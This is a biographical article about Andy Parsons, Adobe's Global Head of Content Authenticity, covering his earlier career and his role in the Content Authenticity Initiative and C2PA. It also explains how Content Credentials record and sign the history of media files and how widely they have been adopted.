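# Andy Parsons: career and role at Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative

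## Who is Andy Parsons, and what is the Content Authenticity Initiative?

Andy Parsons is an engineer and the Global Head of Content Authenticity at Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop. According to a speaker biography for the April 2026 NAB Show, a broadcasting convention, Parsons leads the Adobe team behind the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a community of more than 6,000 members. The CAI promotes a way to record where a picture, video or sound file came from and whether AI was used to make it. Parsons also represents Adobe in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the technical standard for those records.

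Provenance is the history of a media file: who or what made it, when, with which tools, and how it changed afterwards. Cameras and editing programs have long stored part of that history in the file as metadata, such as the date, camera model and caption, but anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata without leaving a trace. Content Credentials, the records that the CAI promotes, contain the same sort of information but are digitally signed, so that later changes to the image or the record can be detected.

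### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a news photographer covers a demonstration with a camera that supports Content Credentials. Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony make such cameras, and Google has added the feature to its Pixel phones, according to a publishers' guide from IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera builds a record that engineers call a manifest. Its everyday name is "Content Credential". According to a C2PA white paper (2025), it has three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are single statements, such as that this camera created this file at this time. Every manifest needs at least two assertions, a list of actions (created, edited, published) and a "hard binding". The hard binding contains a hash, a short string of characters that the camera computes from the image data. Changing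 one pixel produces a different string. The claim ties the assertions together. The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and adds a certificate that lets other people's software check the signature. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

Certificates expire, so the record also needs a trustworthy date. A camera with an internet connection can immediately fetch a signed time-stamp from an outside authority. If the camera has no connection, the C2PA lets someone add the time-stamp later if the certificate is still valid.

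A picture editor now opens the file in Photoshop, crops it and brightens the shadows. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches them. Photoshop therefore writes and signs a second manifest, which lists the edits as actions and contains a new hash of the edited picture. It records the camera's original as an "ingredient" of the new picture and includes the camera's manifest inside the new one. A picture that combines several photographs has several ingredients, each of which may have ingredients of its own. The C2PA compares the result to a family tree in an explainer for general readers.

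The weakness of this arrangement is that readers have to rely on Photoshop's check of the original photograph. Photoshop makes that check when the editor imports the photograph, and records the result in the new manifest. The finished file doesn't usually contain the original pixels, so a reader's software can't test the camera's hash against them. If the editor had cropped the photograph in a program that ignores Content Credentials before importing it into Photoshop, the record would not mention the crop. The C2PA's position is that whoever signs next implicitly vouches for any unrecorded changes, so readers also have to place a good deal of trust in the signer.

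A reader who wants the history can drop the published file into Verify, a free website built by Adobe. Parsons (2023) described the site to a US Senate forum on AI and elections in *Written Statement of Andy Parsons*. Software of this kind recomputes the hash, checks the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list maintained by the C2PA, and then displays the signer, the tools and the edits. Few readers will probably do this, and IPTC acknowledges that audiences do not see Content Credentials by default. LinkedIn is an exception because it shows a small "cr" pin in the corner of a signed image. A browser extension from Adobe adds the pin on other sites.

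### What the signature proves

If the check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. Under the C2PA's current rules, the signer is a product, such as a camera or an editing program. Its maker must show that the product conforms to the specification and its security requirements before the C2PA will recognise its certificates. This signature does not identify the photographer or newspaper. IPTC recommends that publishers add their names through an "identity assertion", which a different group specifies and which needs a second certificate.

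The signature does not prove that the picture is true. A certified camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a genuine photograph of one demonstration can still circulate with a caption about another. False captions may be the more common problem. In Adobe Research's *Content Authenticity and Image Fingerprinting* (2023), an interview, the Adobe scientist John Collomosse says that most misinformation comes from reusing original material out of context. A signed date helps people spot such reuse, but only if they look at it. Content Credentials also do not detect AI-generated images. A generator that supports the standard labels its own output as synthetic, but an image from a generator that doesn't support it has no record to read.

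Parsons has argued that a bare "AI" label would be a poor substitute for an image's full history. His Senate statement gives the example of a campaign that uses AI to clear distractions from the background of a photograph of its candidate shaking hands with voters. AI has altered the picture, but the candidate did shake their hands. A similar problem arose in November 2026, when The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignment. The paper was concerned that AI features, working in ways users might not notice, could leave a photograph with metadata identifying it as AI-generated. The news site anoni.net reports in *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) that, according to Adobe, the labels appear automatically whenever someone uses certain generative tools, the law requires them, and users cannot turn them off. Parsons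 had told the Senate forum that Content Credentials were opt-in, which is evidently no longer true for those tools.

There is less agreement about whether people should distrust pictures that have no Content Credential. The C2PA answers "Maybe" and warns against judging a file purely on whether it has one. Parsons went further in 2023, telling the senators that people who see important content without provenance "will know to be skeptical", and that this was the goal. IPTC hopes for much the same. It is hard to see how this could work until most honest publishers sign their pictures, and many organisations are still building support. A record is also often missing only because a website removed it.

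### When a website strips the record

Social media sites usually discard a picture's metadata on upload, including its Content Credential. They also resize and recompress images, so even if a site kept the record, the new version would fail the hash check unless the site signed it again. LinkedIn displays Content Credentials pins but serves a copy of the picture without the record, so a reader who downloads it cannot check it anywhere else.

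The remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and link the picture to it in another way. One way is a watermark, which hides an identifier in the pixels through changes too small to see. Software reads the identifier and asks the database for the manifest. Another is a fingerprint, a compact description of the image that software computes from the pixels, without changing them, and uses to search the database for a near match. According to Adobe Research, Adobe released fingerprinting in a test version of Photoshop in 2022. Adobe's cloud stores a copy of the manifest when the user signs an image, and Verify can match an image that has lost its manifest back to that copy.

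Watermarks and fingerprints are both less dependable than a hash. A fingerprint finds near matches, so the C2PA recommends that a person check the result. IPTC warns that every current watermarking and fingerprinting method produces some false matches and misses some real ones. Anyone who knows exactly how a watermark works can also work out how to remove it. Adobe has published the design of its own watermark, TrustMark, so IPTC thinks it protects against accidental loss of the record but not against a determined attacker. Neither method can recover a record that nobody stored. Parsons told the Senate forum that the record must be stored, but in the same passage he also said that "you can always go back to the source", which seems too strong.

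News organisations may also remove the record on purpose. An exact time and place can endanger a photographer or a source, and tools for deleting single items from a manifest are not yet widespread. For now, IPTC advises publishers to remove all earlier records at publication and sign the picture again, including only information they are willing to stand behind. Readers must then rely on the newspaper's word for the photograph, because they can no longer trace its record back to the camera.

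### How the CAI and the C2PA began

Adobe was not the first to want cameras that vouch for their pictures. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and the developers of the Guardian Project began building such tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They talked to Apple around 2016 and found they were too early. (Apple announced a signing feature of its own with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.)

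Adobe announced the CAI with The New York Times Company and Twitter on 4 November 2019 at MAX, its creativity conference. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) described the aim as an industry standard for "digital content attribution", which would let creators identify themselves and show how far they had modified a work. The announcement gave few details of how the standard would work. A technical team at Adobe was exploring a framework, other companies were welcome to join, and a summit would follow. Adobe did exhibit a prototype inside Photoshop, according to Neowin's *Twitter, Adobe, NY Times Company design new standard for content authenticity*.

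The case for attribution rested partly on doubts about the main alternative, software that detects fakes. Parsons (2020), in *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, slides from a conference talk some months after he joined Adobe, called detection an arms race and noted that the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for such software, had reached only 65 per cent accuracy. That figure is six years old and is a poor guide to detectors now. Parsons also mentioned a doctored video from May 2019 that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, which Facebook refused to take down. He called it a "cheapfake", a crude edit rather than an AI-made deepfake.

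In October 2020 Parsons said the CAI's mission was to write the standard itself. The slides already describe assertions, claims, signatures and ingredients in much the form that the C2PA uses today, and they set out plans for a formal CAI consortium with a charter and working groups. On 22 February 2021 a new body, the C2PA (2021), announced its formation with six founding members: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that makes secure photo-capture technology. Microsoft and the BBC had been leading a parallel effort, Project Origin, to attach signals to news items so that audiences could check their integrity. The C2PA took over the technical specifications of both efforts, while the CAI and Project Origin continued with prototypes, education and persuading others to adopt the technology. Neither of the CAI's two launch partners was a founding member of the C2PA,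 though Twitter joined that May, according to the C2PA's list of announcements.

### Adobe, the CAI and the C2PA

People who write about Parsons easily confuse the C2PA, the CAI and Adobe, and Adobe's own staff have done so too. In April 2023, two years after the C2PA took over the specification, Adobe Research still described the CAI as a developer of open standards. The demonstration photograph illustrates the difference. The C2PA defined the format of the photograph's record, the newspaper's website may use free CAI code to read that record, and the picture editor worked in a product that Adobe sells.

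Parsons works for Adobe, which has built Content Credentials into Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere. In October 2024, Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) described a planned free web app for creators who want to sign their work. The agenda for Adobe's webinar *Building Trust with Customers in the Age of AI* (2026), in which Parsons spoke, included a version for companies, Adobe Content Authenticity for Enterprise. Adobe therefore has a commercial interest in the standard as well as a civic one.

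The CAI recruits members and publishes open-source software. Its members include news agencies, camera makers, civil society groups and a record company, and it helps them with prototypes, among other things. Parsons told the podcast Creativity Squared in 2023 that the software ranges from low-level libraries for servers to development kits for phones and ready-made parts for websites. The initiative is less separate from Adobe than its name suggests, since Parsons' job at the time, Senior Director of the CAI, was at Adobe.

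The C2PA writes the specification and runs the conformance programme. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and has its own membership, which IPTC put at more than 400 organisations in July 2026. Any member can take part in the Technical Working Group, which drafts the specification and decides by consensus. Anyone can use the specification without joining the C2PA or paying a royalty. Parsons told Creativity Squared that the standard is not an Adobe technology. Adobe does not own it, but has played a large part in developing it. The company holds a seat on the Steering Committee, alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and Leonard Rosenthol, a senior principal scientist at Adobe, chaired the Technical Working Group when the C2PA (2022) presented its new specification in January 2022.

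## What did Parsons do before joining Adobe?

Parsons trained as an electrical engineer, worked as a jazz saxophonist and then ran software engineering at several New York companies, two of which he co-founded. His recent biographies usually name three employers from those years: Happify, McKinsey Academy and Workframe. An older biography, in the *Speaker Information* for the March 2012 PyCon, a conference for Python programmers, adds four earlier ones, including the one where his job most resembled his work at Adobe.

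### Engineering and jazz

Parsons has a Bachelor of Science in electrical engineering from Tufts University, according to *Andy Parsons*, his author page on Adobe's blog. He also attended the Manhattan School of Music, but his biographies differ on whether he took a degree there. He "studied Saxophone and Jazz Composition" at the school, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Andy Parsons*, written when the CAI had about 2,500 members. He "earned a Master of Arts in Jazz Composition", according to NAB Show's 2026 biography. The two accounts are compatible, since short biographies often omit degrees, but the degree appears only in the later one, without a year, and neither biography comes from the school.

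According to both biographies, Parsons then worked for years as a professional jazz musician. He seems to have kept playing after he moved into software. PyCon's 2012 biography still called him a professional jazz saxophonist, though he had already run engineering at several companies, and QA Wolf's podcast page *Andy Parsons* calls the saxophone his "side hustle" at Adobe. He discussed his path from aspiring musician to start-up co-founder in that podcast's first episode. At PyCon he gave a five-minute talk titled "A Startup Junkie's Journey to Python via Java, C#, Ruby and Scala". When and why he took his first software job is unclear. The first employer on PyCon's list is Juice Software, where he ran engineering, but the entry has no date.

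### Photographs, local news and books

The next company on the list, Digital Railroad, started in 2004 and offered professional photographers an online archive where buyers could find and license their pictures. It charged $195 to set up an account and $49.95 a month after that, according to Adorama's *How did Digital Railroad get derailed?* (2008). The company aimed to give photographers working alone the reach of a large picture agency.

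Digital Railroad ran out of money in October 2008. According to an insider quoted in Selling Stock's *Digital Railroad Insider Sheds Light on What Went Wrong*, the company had expected revenue of $2.5 million that year, half of it from its picture marketplace, and was on course to pay photographers $1 million in royalties. Existing investors were willing to put in more only if a new investor led the round. None did, and the company closed. Greene's *Digital Railroad De-railed* reproduces the closing notice, which warned photographers that they might have only 24 hours to reach their archives. Parsons ran engineering at the company, but PyCon's biography doesn't date the job, so he may have left well before it closed.

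Parsons then ran engineering at Outside.in, which, according to Nieman Lab, gathered local news from around the web and placed it on maps. AOL bought the company in March 2011 to strengthen Patch, its network of local news sites. AOL reportedly paid under $10 million, according to Fox Business' *AOL Acquires Local News Aggregator Outside.in for its Patch News Site*.

By May 2011 Parsons was chief technology officer (CTO) of Bookish, a website for discovering books. The trade magazine Book Business independently confirms this, although it names his previous employer as "Outside magazine", apparently a slip for Outside.in. Three large publishers, Hachette, Penguin and Simon & Schuster, paid for Bookish. According to the announcement quoted in *Coming Soon* (Price, 2011), Bookish would recommend books from many publishers, stay editorially independent of its backers and open that summer.

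Bookish did not open that summer. Its first chief executive left while the site was still in development, Publishers Weekly reported, and the replacement had to work out a new timetable. Parsons had also left by March 2012, roughly a year before the site launched in early 2013. The publishers sold it in January 2014 to Zola Books, a digital start-up, and at least 10 of Bookish's 22 employees were to lose their jobs, according to the Associated Press (2014).

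### Happify

When Parsons spoke at PyCon, he was co-founder and CTO of a "yet-to-be-named NYC startup". This was presumably Happify, which Tomer Ben-Kiki, Ofer Leidner and Parsons founded in New York in 2012, according to its profile on the recruitment site Wellfound. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* (2019) places the founding later, with the founders starting work after the 2013 sale of Oberon, a casual-games company, and launching Happify two years after that. The PyCon biography makes 2012 the more likely founding date.

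Happify grew out of positive psychology, the study of what helps people to thrive. The founders thought that lessons about behaviour from computer games could make its findings easier to put into practice, and they brought in eight designers and researchers to build an app with exercises for five skills. Tel Aviv University's *TAU alums develop happiness app* (2015) mentions savouring moments and appreciating what other people do, and puts the number of users at more than a million by November 2015. The Innovator and Wellfound both confirm that Parsons helped found the company. The university credits the app to Ben-Kiki and Leidner alone, but this is weak evidence against his role because it was writing about its own graduates, and Parsons is not one.

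The founders first offered Happify directly to the public as a wellness app. It grew steadily, but they decided they could reach a larger market by selling to businesses, and the company's customers came to include employers, health plans and drug companies. The company later renamed itself Twill. Parsons' biographies generally call the company a platform for "digital therapeutics", meaning software intended to treat a health condition. That term fits the later company better than the original consumer app. It isn't clear when Parsons left or how much of the change happened while he was there.

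### McKinsey Academy and Workframe

Parsons also served as CTO of McKinsey Academy. The Academy is the part of the consulting firm McKinsey that trains clients' staff and develops their leaders, according to an employee's entry in the database LittleSis. His biographies are the only evidence for this job, and they give no dates. The order in which they list his jobs suggests that he held it between Happify and Workframe, sometime between 2012 and 2016. NAB Show's biography lists him as CTO of McKinsey's "educational technology group", which is probably the same job. The biographies also describe the Academy's platform as "groundbreaking" without explaining what was new about it.

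The evidence for Workframe is much better. Bisnow, a commercial property news site, reports in *Workframe Upgrade Allows Corporate Tenants To Manage A Portfolio Of Projects* that Robert Moore, Parsons and Matthew Smith founded the company in New York in 2016. Moore was chief executive and Parsons was CTO.

Workframe made software for managing office projects, such as moves, refits and repairs. A company fitting out a new office has to deal with a leasing broker, a landlord, architects and workplace designers, who mostly kept one another informed by email. Moore told Bisnow that Workframe was mainly replacing email, which was "not a great system of record". Workframe put a project's tasks and documents in one place where everyone involved could see them. Parsons described a phone app in which a user taps a button to mark a job as in progress or complete. Workframe's customers were mainly large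 corporate tenants, some with 50 or more offices around the world.

In May 2018 the property broker Newmark Knight Frank led a $9.5 million funding round for Workframe, joined by the investment firms MetaProp and Venrock. Newmark also planned to use Workframe across its business in the United States. Moore welcomed this, explaining in a GlobeSt.com article, *About That Venture Funding Round That NKF Led*, that traditional investors knew less about commercial property. He also said that some of the money would go toward features for brokers and landlords.

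Workframe was acquired in 2019, according to several of Parsons' biographies, which don't name the buyer. They also tend to leave out the other founders. SXSW's *Andy Parsons* (from the 2022 festival), *Andy Parsons* from the Washington think tank ITIF (still online in 2026), and NAB Show's biography all say he "founded" Workframe but "co-founded" Happify, so a reader would naturally assume he was Workframe's only founder.

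Parsons' own profile line on Wellfound also lists him as CTO of Managed by Q, which ran a platform for ordering and managing office services. WeWork (2019), the shared-office company, announced in April 2019 that it was buying Managed by Q. The profile lists this job ahead of Workframe and mentions Workframe's sale, so Parsons may have held it in the months between that sale and his move to Adobe. However, the line gives no dates, and no other biography mentions the job.

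Even counting Managed by Q, Parsons has eight named employers, and he is listed as CTO at six of them. The host of The Trusted Web's podcast *Digital Content Provenance* introduced him as a former CTO of "over a dozen companies", which is probably an exaggeration unless the host was also counting start-ups that Parsons had advised.

### Clojure/NYC

Outside these jobs, Parsons helped to run Clojure/NYC, a group for users of the Clojure programming language. According to CEPIC (2021), an association of picture agencies that had invited him to speak, he was the group's organiser and it grew to several thousand members "under his stewardship".

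The group's own notices support part of this. Clojure NYC's *Covert Clojure Lightning Talks* (2017) announced that meetings would resume that March after a break. It listed the hosts as "Brian B. and Andy P.", the second presumably Parsons, so he had at least one fellow organiser by then. Meetup's *How to Write Lisp at Parties and Get Away With It*, the notice for a talk on live-coding music and visuals, lists Workframe as a sponsor supplying space, food and drink. Only the biographies give the membership figure, and the notices don't show how much of the growth was due to Parsons.

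### Did these companies serve creative professionals?

Many of Parsons' biographies contain the sentence "Throughout his career, Andy has worked to empower creative professionals with innovative technologies." The biography that CEPIC published in January 2021 does not include it. CEPIC's *Speaker of the day* (2022), an otherwise similar text from May of that year, does, so somebody seems to have added the sentence after Parsons started at Adobe.

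When Parsons announced his move to Adobe in *Welcome Andy Parsons*, he wrote that the CAI united his passions for "helping creators expand their potential" and for helping them reach audiences. There is no particular reason to doubt this, especially since he had earned a living as a musician. But this describes his interests, and most of the companies he worked for had customers other than creators.

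Digital Railroad is the clear exception, because photographers paid for it to help them sell their work. Oddly, it is one of the jobs that the later biographies omit. Bookish was meant to connect readers with authors, but publishers backed it and its intended users were readers. Outside.in gathered news for local audiences. Happify sold wellbeing products, first to the public and then to businesses, and McKinsey Academy trained the staff of McKinsey's clients.

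Workframe is harder to classify, because architects and designers did use it. The biographies emphasize these users more than Bisnow's report does. CEPIC's 2021 text described Workframe as a "visual project management platform for commercial architecture". The 2022 texts dropped the words "project management", although some later ones include them, and by 2026 NAB Show was calling it "a visual collaboration platform for architecture teams". That last description omits Workframe's main customers, which were companies managing their offices. The claim about Parsons' whole career is therefore too broad, since it fits one company well and perhaps two others in part.

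Some of Parsons's earlier skills carried over to the CAI. He had led engineers building websites, phone apps and the services behind them, and the CAI publishes free code for all of these. He had also helped keep Clojure/NYC, a group of volunteer programmers, going, which is useful practice for getting outside developers to adopt and improve open-source tools. His work at Workframe may have been relevant too, since the company had to persuade separate firms to keep one shared record of a project instead of trading emails. A Content Credential also depends on several companies adding to the same record, though there is no sign that Adobe hired Parsons for this reason.

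His earlier jobs, as the biographies describe them, did not involve cryptography or writing technical standards, both of which are central to Content Credentials. In 2023 he told Creativity Squared that he was "not a journalist or a photojournalist" and that, to learn what newsrooms needed, he listened to colleagues at Adobe, one of whom had run the Associated Press's photo operation for many years.

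## How did Parsons come to lead the initiative, and what has the work produced?

Parsons joined Adobe, probably in early 2020, after the CAI's launch in November 2019. His undated welcome post mentions the launch "in November" and a kickoff event at Adobe's headquarters "last month", so it can't have appeared before December 2019. It must also predate 3 August 2020, when Adobe's blog carried an article by Parsons about the CAI. Parsons wrote that the ideas behind the initiative had been "incubating in the halls of Adobe for years" by the time he arrived. He has since written more than once that "we co-founded" the CAI, but because he joined after the launch, "we" must mean Adobe.

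His first job title is uncertain. The introduction to the post welcomes him as Adobe's "new Director of the Content Authenticity Initiative", but he writes that he has joined as its "Head of Engineering". Either way, he wrote that he was excited to lead the team. It isn't clear who recruited him. The post quotes Scott Belsky, the chief product officer who had announced the CAI at MAX, but doesn't say that Belsky hired him, and Parsons' biographies don't cover the hiring.

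Besides wanting to help creators, Parsons thought the work was timely because people were seeing far more digital content than before, and their means of finding out where it came from had not kept up. AI fakes were improving, and simpler deceptions, such as attributing a picture to the wrong source, were also becoming more common. He did not want the remedy to discourage editing. "Editing photographs is good", he wrote, and so is satire. He thought viewers needed to see the chain of changes so that they could judge the editor's intent for themselves. That may be difficult, because a list of edits shows what somebody did to a picture but not why.

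Parsons named education, detection and attribution as the "three pillars of online trust". The CAI would concentrate on attribution and work with other organisations on education and detection.

### From slides to software

The CAI published a white paper on attribution in August 2020, and that October Parsons presented the design to IPTC's photo metadata conference. He said the engineers wanted to invent as little new technology as possible. Users could choose whether to store their records in the cloud. People who handled a file later could remove certain statements from its record, but nobody could alter a signed statement. The work covered the specification, prototypes with partners, and Adobe's own Creative Cloud programs. A test version in Photoshop was among the next milestones. By Parsons' account, Content Credentials had been in Photoshop for about a year by the spring of 2023.

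After the C2PA took over the specification in 2021, the CAI's main technical job was to make it usable. In May 2023, Parsons described the plan to Creativity Squared as a set of layers. The bottom layer is the open standard, a document of about a hundred pages. He said such a document is "pretty far from getting it into your product", especially for a start-up or a lone developer, so the CAI provides free code and ready-made display components as the layers above it. According to Parsons, the same code runs in Photoshop, Lightroom and Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Outside developers had also found uses he had not imagined, such as signing footage from body cameras.

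Adobe applied the system to old pictures as well. By May 2023, every file customers downloaded from Adobe Stock, its picture library, came with a Content Credential. For older pictures, the credential shows only that Adobe Stock delivered the file, not who took the photograph, so it is useful to people who already trust Adobe Stock to check its sources.

In the same month, Adobe released free media literacy courses for middle schools, high schools and higher education as part of the education pillar. It had developed them with partners from New York University. A course for developers, which the CAI built with a company called Pixelstream, followed in 2025.

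Other people did much of this work. Adobe Research credits several scientists for the fingerprinting that reconnects a picture with its lost record. Eric Nguyen, a CAI-sponsored intern mentored by John Collomosse, developed a new fingerprinting method, published in 2021. Simon Jenni built the model that checks possible matches and rejects false ones, and Nick Bryan collaborated on audio. Collomosse said that Parsons' team handled education and adoption as well as technical matters. Parsons relied for advice about newsrooms on a colleague from the Associated Press, probably Santiago Lyon, a former war photographer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *4,000 members* includes a picture of Lyon at work in Sarajevo in 1992.

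The most visible product for individual creators is the Adobe Content Authenticity app. Adobe announced it on 8 October 2024 and promised a public beta in the first quarter of 2025, which arrived slightly late, on 24 April. The free app lets people sign photographs, videos and sound files. Parsons pointed out to Watson (2024), in *Adobe's Andy Parsons discusses efforts to combat disinformation*, that users don't need a Creative Cloud subscription. Adobe based its case for the app partly on its own survey, in which 91 per cent of creators wanted a reliable way to attach attribution to their work. Users can also add a signal asking AI companies not to train on their work, which is effective only if those companies choose to respect it.

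In the Fast Company article *These 4 technologists of the year drove useful innovations in 2024*, Rubin chose Parsons as one of the four. TIME also listed him among the "Innovators" in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*, an honour he said he accepted on behalf of the CAI team and the wider community.

### What Parsons asked the Senate for

In May 2023 Parsons was reluctant to call for legislation. He told Creativity Squared that it was "not for me to decide" whether the technology needed a law behind it, though any law on disclosure should settle on a single standard. Six months later he asked Congress for several requirements. His written statement for the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), dated 8 November, was for a session on elections and democracy and made four recommendations:

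- Congress should consider requiring political campaigns to attach Content Credentials to their online communications. Adobe had already recommended a similar rule to the Federal Election Commission.
- Congress should require provenance data to stay with a file wherever it goes, because platforms might otherwise strip it out.
- Federal agencies should publish standards and best practices for the state and local officials who run elections.
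- The House and Senate should embed provenance in their own digital content.

In the statement, Parsons argued that software for detecting fakes could not replace provenance records. Its error rates were too high for the public to rely on, and it usually worked too late, after millions of people had seen the fake. "You can't retract lies at scale", he wrote. The timing argument is stronger because it applies even to a very accurate detector if people use it only after a fake has spread. But provenance also has a timing problem, since readers have to check the record before they share the picture.

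The first recommendation partly conflicts with the rest of the statement, which describes Content Credentials as opt-in and says creators may have good reasons to withhold information. A campaign has a weaker claim to anonymity than a photographer in danger, so an exception for campaigns is defensible. Adobe also stood to gain commercially. Parsons took a softer position in October 2024. Watson reports that Adobe did not think legislation strictly necessary, though Parsons thought it could help.

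The laws that now affect Adobe's users work differently from Parsons's campaign proposal. Adobe attributes its automatic AI labels to the California AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*. These laws place the labeling duty on companies that provide generative AI tools, regardless of who uses them or why.

### What the membership figures show

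In *5,000 members*, the CAI announced that it had added 1,000 members in eight months. Parsons's year-end review for the CAI, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, puts the total at more than 6,000, the figure NAB Show still used in April 2026.

| Date | CAI members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 1,300 | Creativity Squared |
| November 2023 | more than 2,000 | Parsons |
| October 2024 | more than 3,700 | Adobe |
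| Late 2024 | 4,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| Mid-2025 | 5,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| End of 2025 | more than 6,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |

All of these figures come from Adobe or the CAI, and they measure interest better than use. Parsons urged every listener of Creativity Squared to join the CAI, and the host, who runs a social media agency, was already a member. Parsons said at the time that "hundreds" of members were implementing the technology, which could well have been a minority.

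C2PA (2026) made a much larger claim in February, that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" have live applications of Content Credentials. Taken literally, this would mean practically every CAI member had a working product. It seems more likely that the C2PA took the CAI's membership total and described it as a count of users.

Members can also object to how the technology works in practice, as The New York Times did with Photoshop 2027.

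Counting signed files would be a better measure of use, but not of enthusiasm, because a signed file no longer shows that its creator chose to sign it. Adobe has been adding C2PA metadata to its apps since August 2026, including the compulsory AI labels. One Lightroom user found such a label on exported photographs even with Content Credentials switched off, and a moderator on Adobe's forum said this was by design.

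### The 2023 forecast

Parsons told Creativity Squared in May 2023 that he expected broad adoption "within the next year or two, and certainly within three years", and added, "if not, then we're doing something wrong." He hedged a little, saying that people are bad at predictions and that he would have said five years when the project began. By May 2026, three years later, many makers of cameras, AI generators and editing software had adopted Content Credentials, but most of the public still had little contact with them.

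His forecast came closest to being right about cameras. When he made it, Leica and Nikon had shown models with the feature but were not yet selling them. According to Watson, companies representing 90 per cent of the camera market supported the standard by October 2024, and Sony added the feature to a professional video camera, the PXW-Z300, in 2025. The 90 per cent figure measures manufacturers' support, so it is weak evidence of how many photographers own a suitable camera or turn the feature on.

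Phone makers were slower to adopt Content Credentials. In October 2024 only Google had made much progress, and Parsons told Watson that one member of the industry was "notably absent", presumably Apple. Google launched the Pixel 10 with Content Credentials in 2025, and Parsons wrote in his year-end review that this put provenance "into the hands of millions of people".

Apple then chose a different system, called Reference Image (Apple, 2026). In this optional mode, the camera sensor of an iPhone 18 Pro signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's other software can access them. Apple's servers later turn the signed data into a viewable picture. Apple criticises systems based on the C2PA standard because they attach the record after capture and can be compromised at any point in the editing chain without the viewer being able to tell. It also warns that these systems can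 link a picture to a person or device, which could endanger a photographer.

Apple is promoting its own product here, but the first criticism is partly fair for edited pictures. Gregory, who worked on the C2PA's guiding principles, considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable yet. However, it solves a narrower problem. The phone keeps the reference image beside the ordinary photograph so that a viewer can compare them, but it doesn't provide a history of edits across different programs. Parsons said in 2023 that there should be one standard, because fifteen would be "effectively, you know, zero ways", though he would gladly embrace something better than the C2PA's. A rival from one of the largest phone makers makes a single standard harder to achieve.

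In 2023, Parsons called social media "the missing piece", and to a large extent it still is. His five-year review in October 2024 listed TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn among recent adopters, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its Steering Committee. But most platforms still discard the provenance record. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram, which Meta owns, is making creators more responsible for labeling AI-generated images and videos themselves. Instagram would have less reason to do this if it could rely on the files to carry that information. Kaptur's *the content authenticity initiative 2025 summit* described the technology as a working reality but said that it still had to "escape the confines of expert circles" and become simpler.

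Governments have probably done more for adoption by passing laws than by signing their own content. Parsons wrote in his year-end review that regulation "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025", though he insisted that it did not create the CAI's mission. The US Department of Defense had begun using Content Credentials on images on its media site, DVIDS, by October 2024. Two years later, the British government was only starting a trial. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, published on 6 October 2026, announced that it would last a few weeks and cover some of its digital content. Parsons had predicted that by mid-2025 people would no longer need introductory conversations about the technology, but the British announcement has a section explaining what Content Credentials are.

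## What are Parsons' present title and duties at Adobe and in the C2PA?

Parsons is Adobe's Global Head of Content Authenticity. Adobe gave him that title on the page for a webinar series from summer 2026, and the page was unchanged in mid-November. The page may be out of date, but there is no sign that he has changed jobs since.

Parsons' earlier titles placed him specifically in the CAI. SXSW and CEPIC called him its Senior Director in 2022, and he used the same title in his Senate statement. NAB Show was using his new title by April 2026, and CEPIC's *Andy Parsons (Adobe/C2PA)*, the listing for a talk that May, also gives it.

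| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2020 | Director, or Head of Engineering | Parsons |
| 2022 | Senior Director | SXSW, CEPIC |
| November 2023 | Senior Director | Parsons |
| April 2026 | Global Head | NAB Show |
| Summer 2026 | Global Head | Adobe |

It isn't clear when between late 2023 and spring 2026 the title changed, or how much the job changed with it. "Content Authenticity" is broader than the CAI, so the new title may reflect that Parsons also presents Adobe's paid products, or it may only be a tidier name for work he was already doing.

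Several of these titles still appear online. Adobe's English-language blog lists Parsons as a Senior Director, and its French blog lists him as a Director. A second NAB Show page uses the Senior Director title, and ITIF gives the new title in the heading and the old one in the text directly below. One CAI post calls him "Global Director", which is probably a mistake.

### The job at Adobe

Besides leading the team behind the CAI, Parsons works with engineers, standards bodies and outside companies to build C2PA technology into creative tools, publishing systems and distribution platforms, according to NAB Show's older biography. His biographies don't include the size of the team or whom he reports to, so it is hard to tell which product decisions are his.

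In 2026 Parsons was also promoting Adobe Content Authenticity for Enterprise, which is less well known than Adobe's free app for creators. Adobe's slides for his webinar introduce the product with the example of a marketer who wants to use a picture in a new campaign. She needs to find out who made it, what the licence allows, whether AI was involved and whether anyone has approved it. In this example, that information is scattered across several systems, and some of it is lost each time the file is passed on.

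Adobe's solution is to attach the information to the picture as a Content Credential, so staff can search by it. "Private Content Credentials" let a company track every version of a picture without showing confidential details to outsiders. Unlike with a news photograph, the company both writes the record and is its main reader, so the system can be useful even if social media sites strip the record and the public never looks at it. That may make it easier to get working than the public version.

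### Public speaking

Parsons also advocates publicly for the technology. On 5 March 2026 he took part in "Context Matters: Building Trust in Digital Content", an event on Capitol Hill that ITIF presented with the C2PA. He was scheduled to speak at NAB Show on 18 April and at a CEPIC session called "Protecting Real Content Online" on 8 May.

His audiences can't always know whether they are hearing from Adobe or from the C2PA. CEPIC's listing put both names after his.

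### His roles in the C2PA

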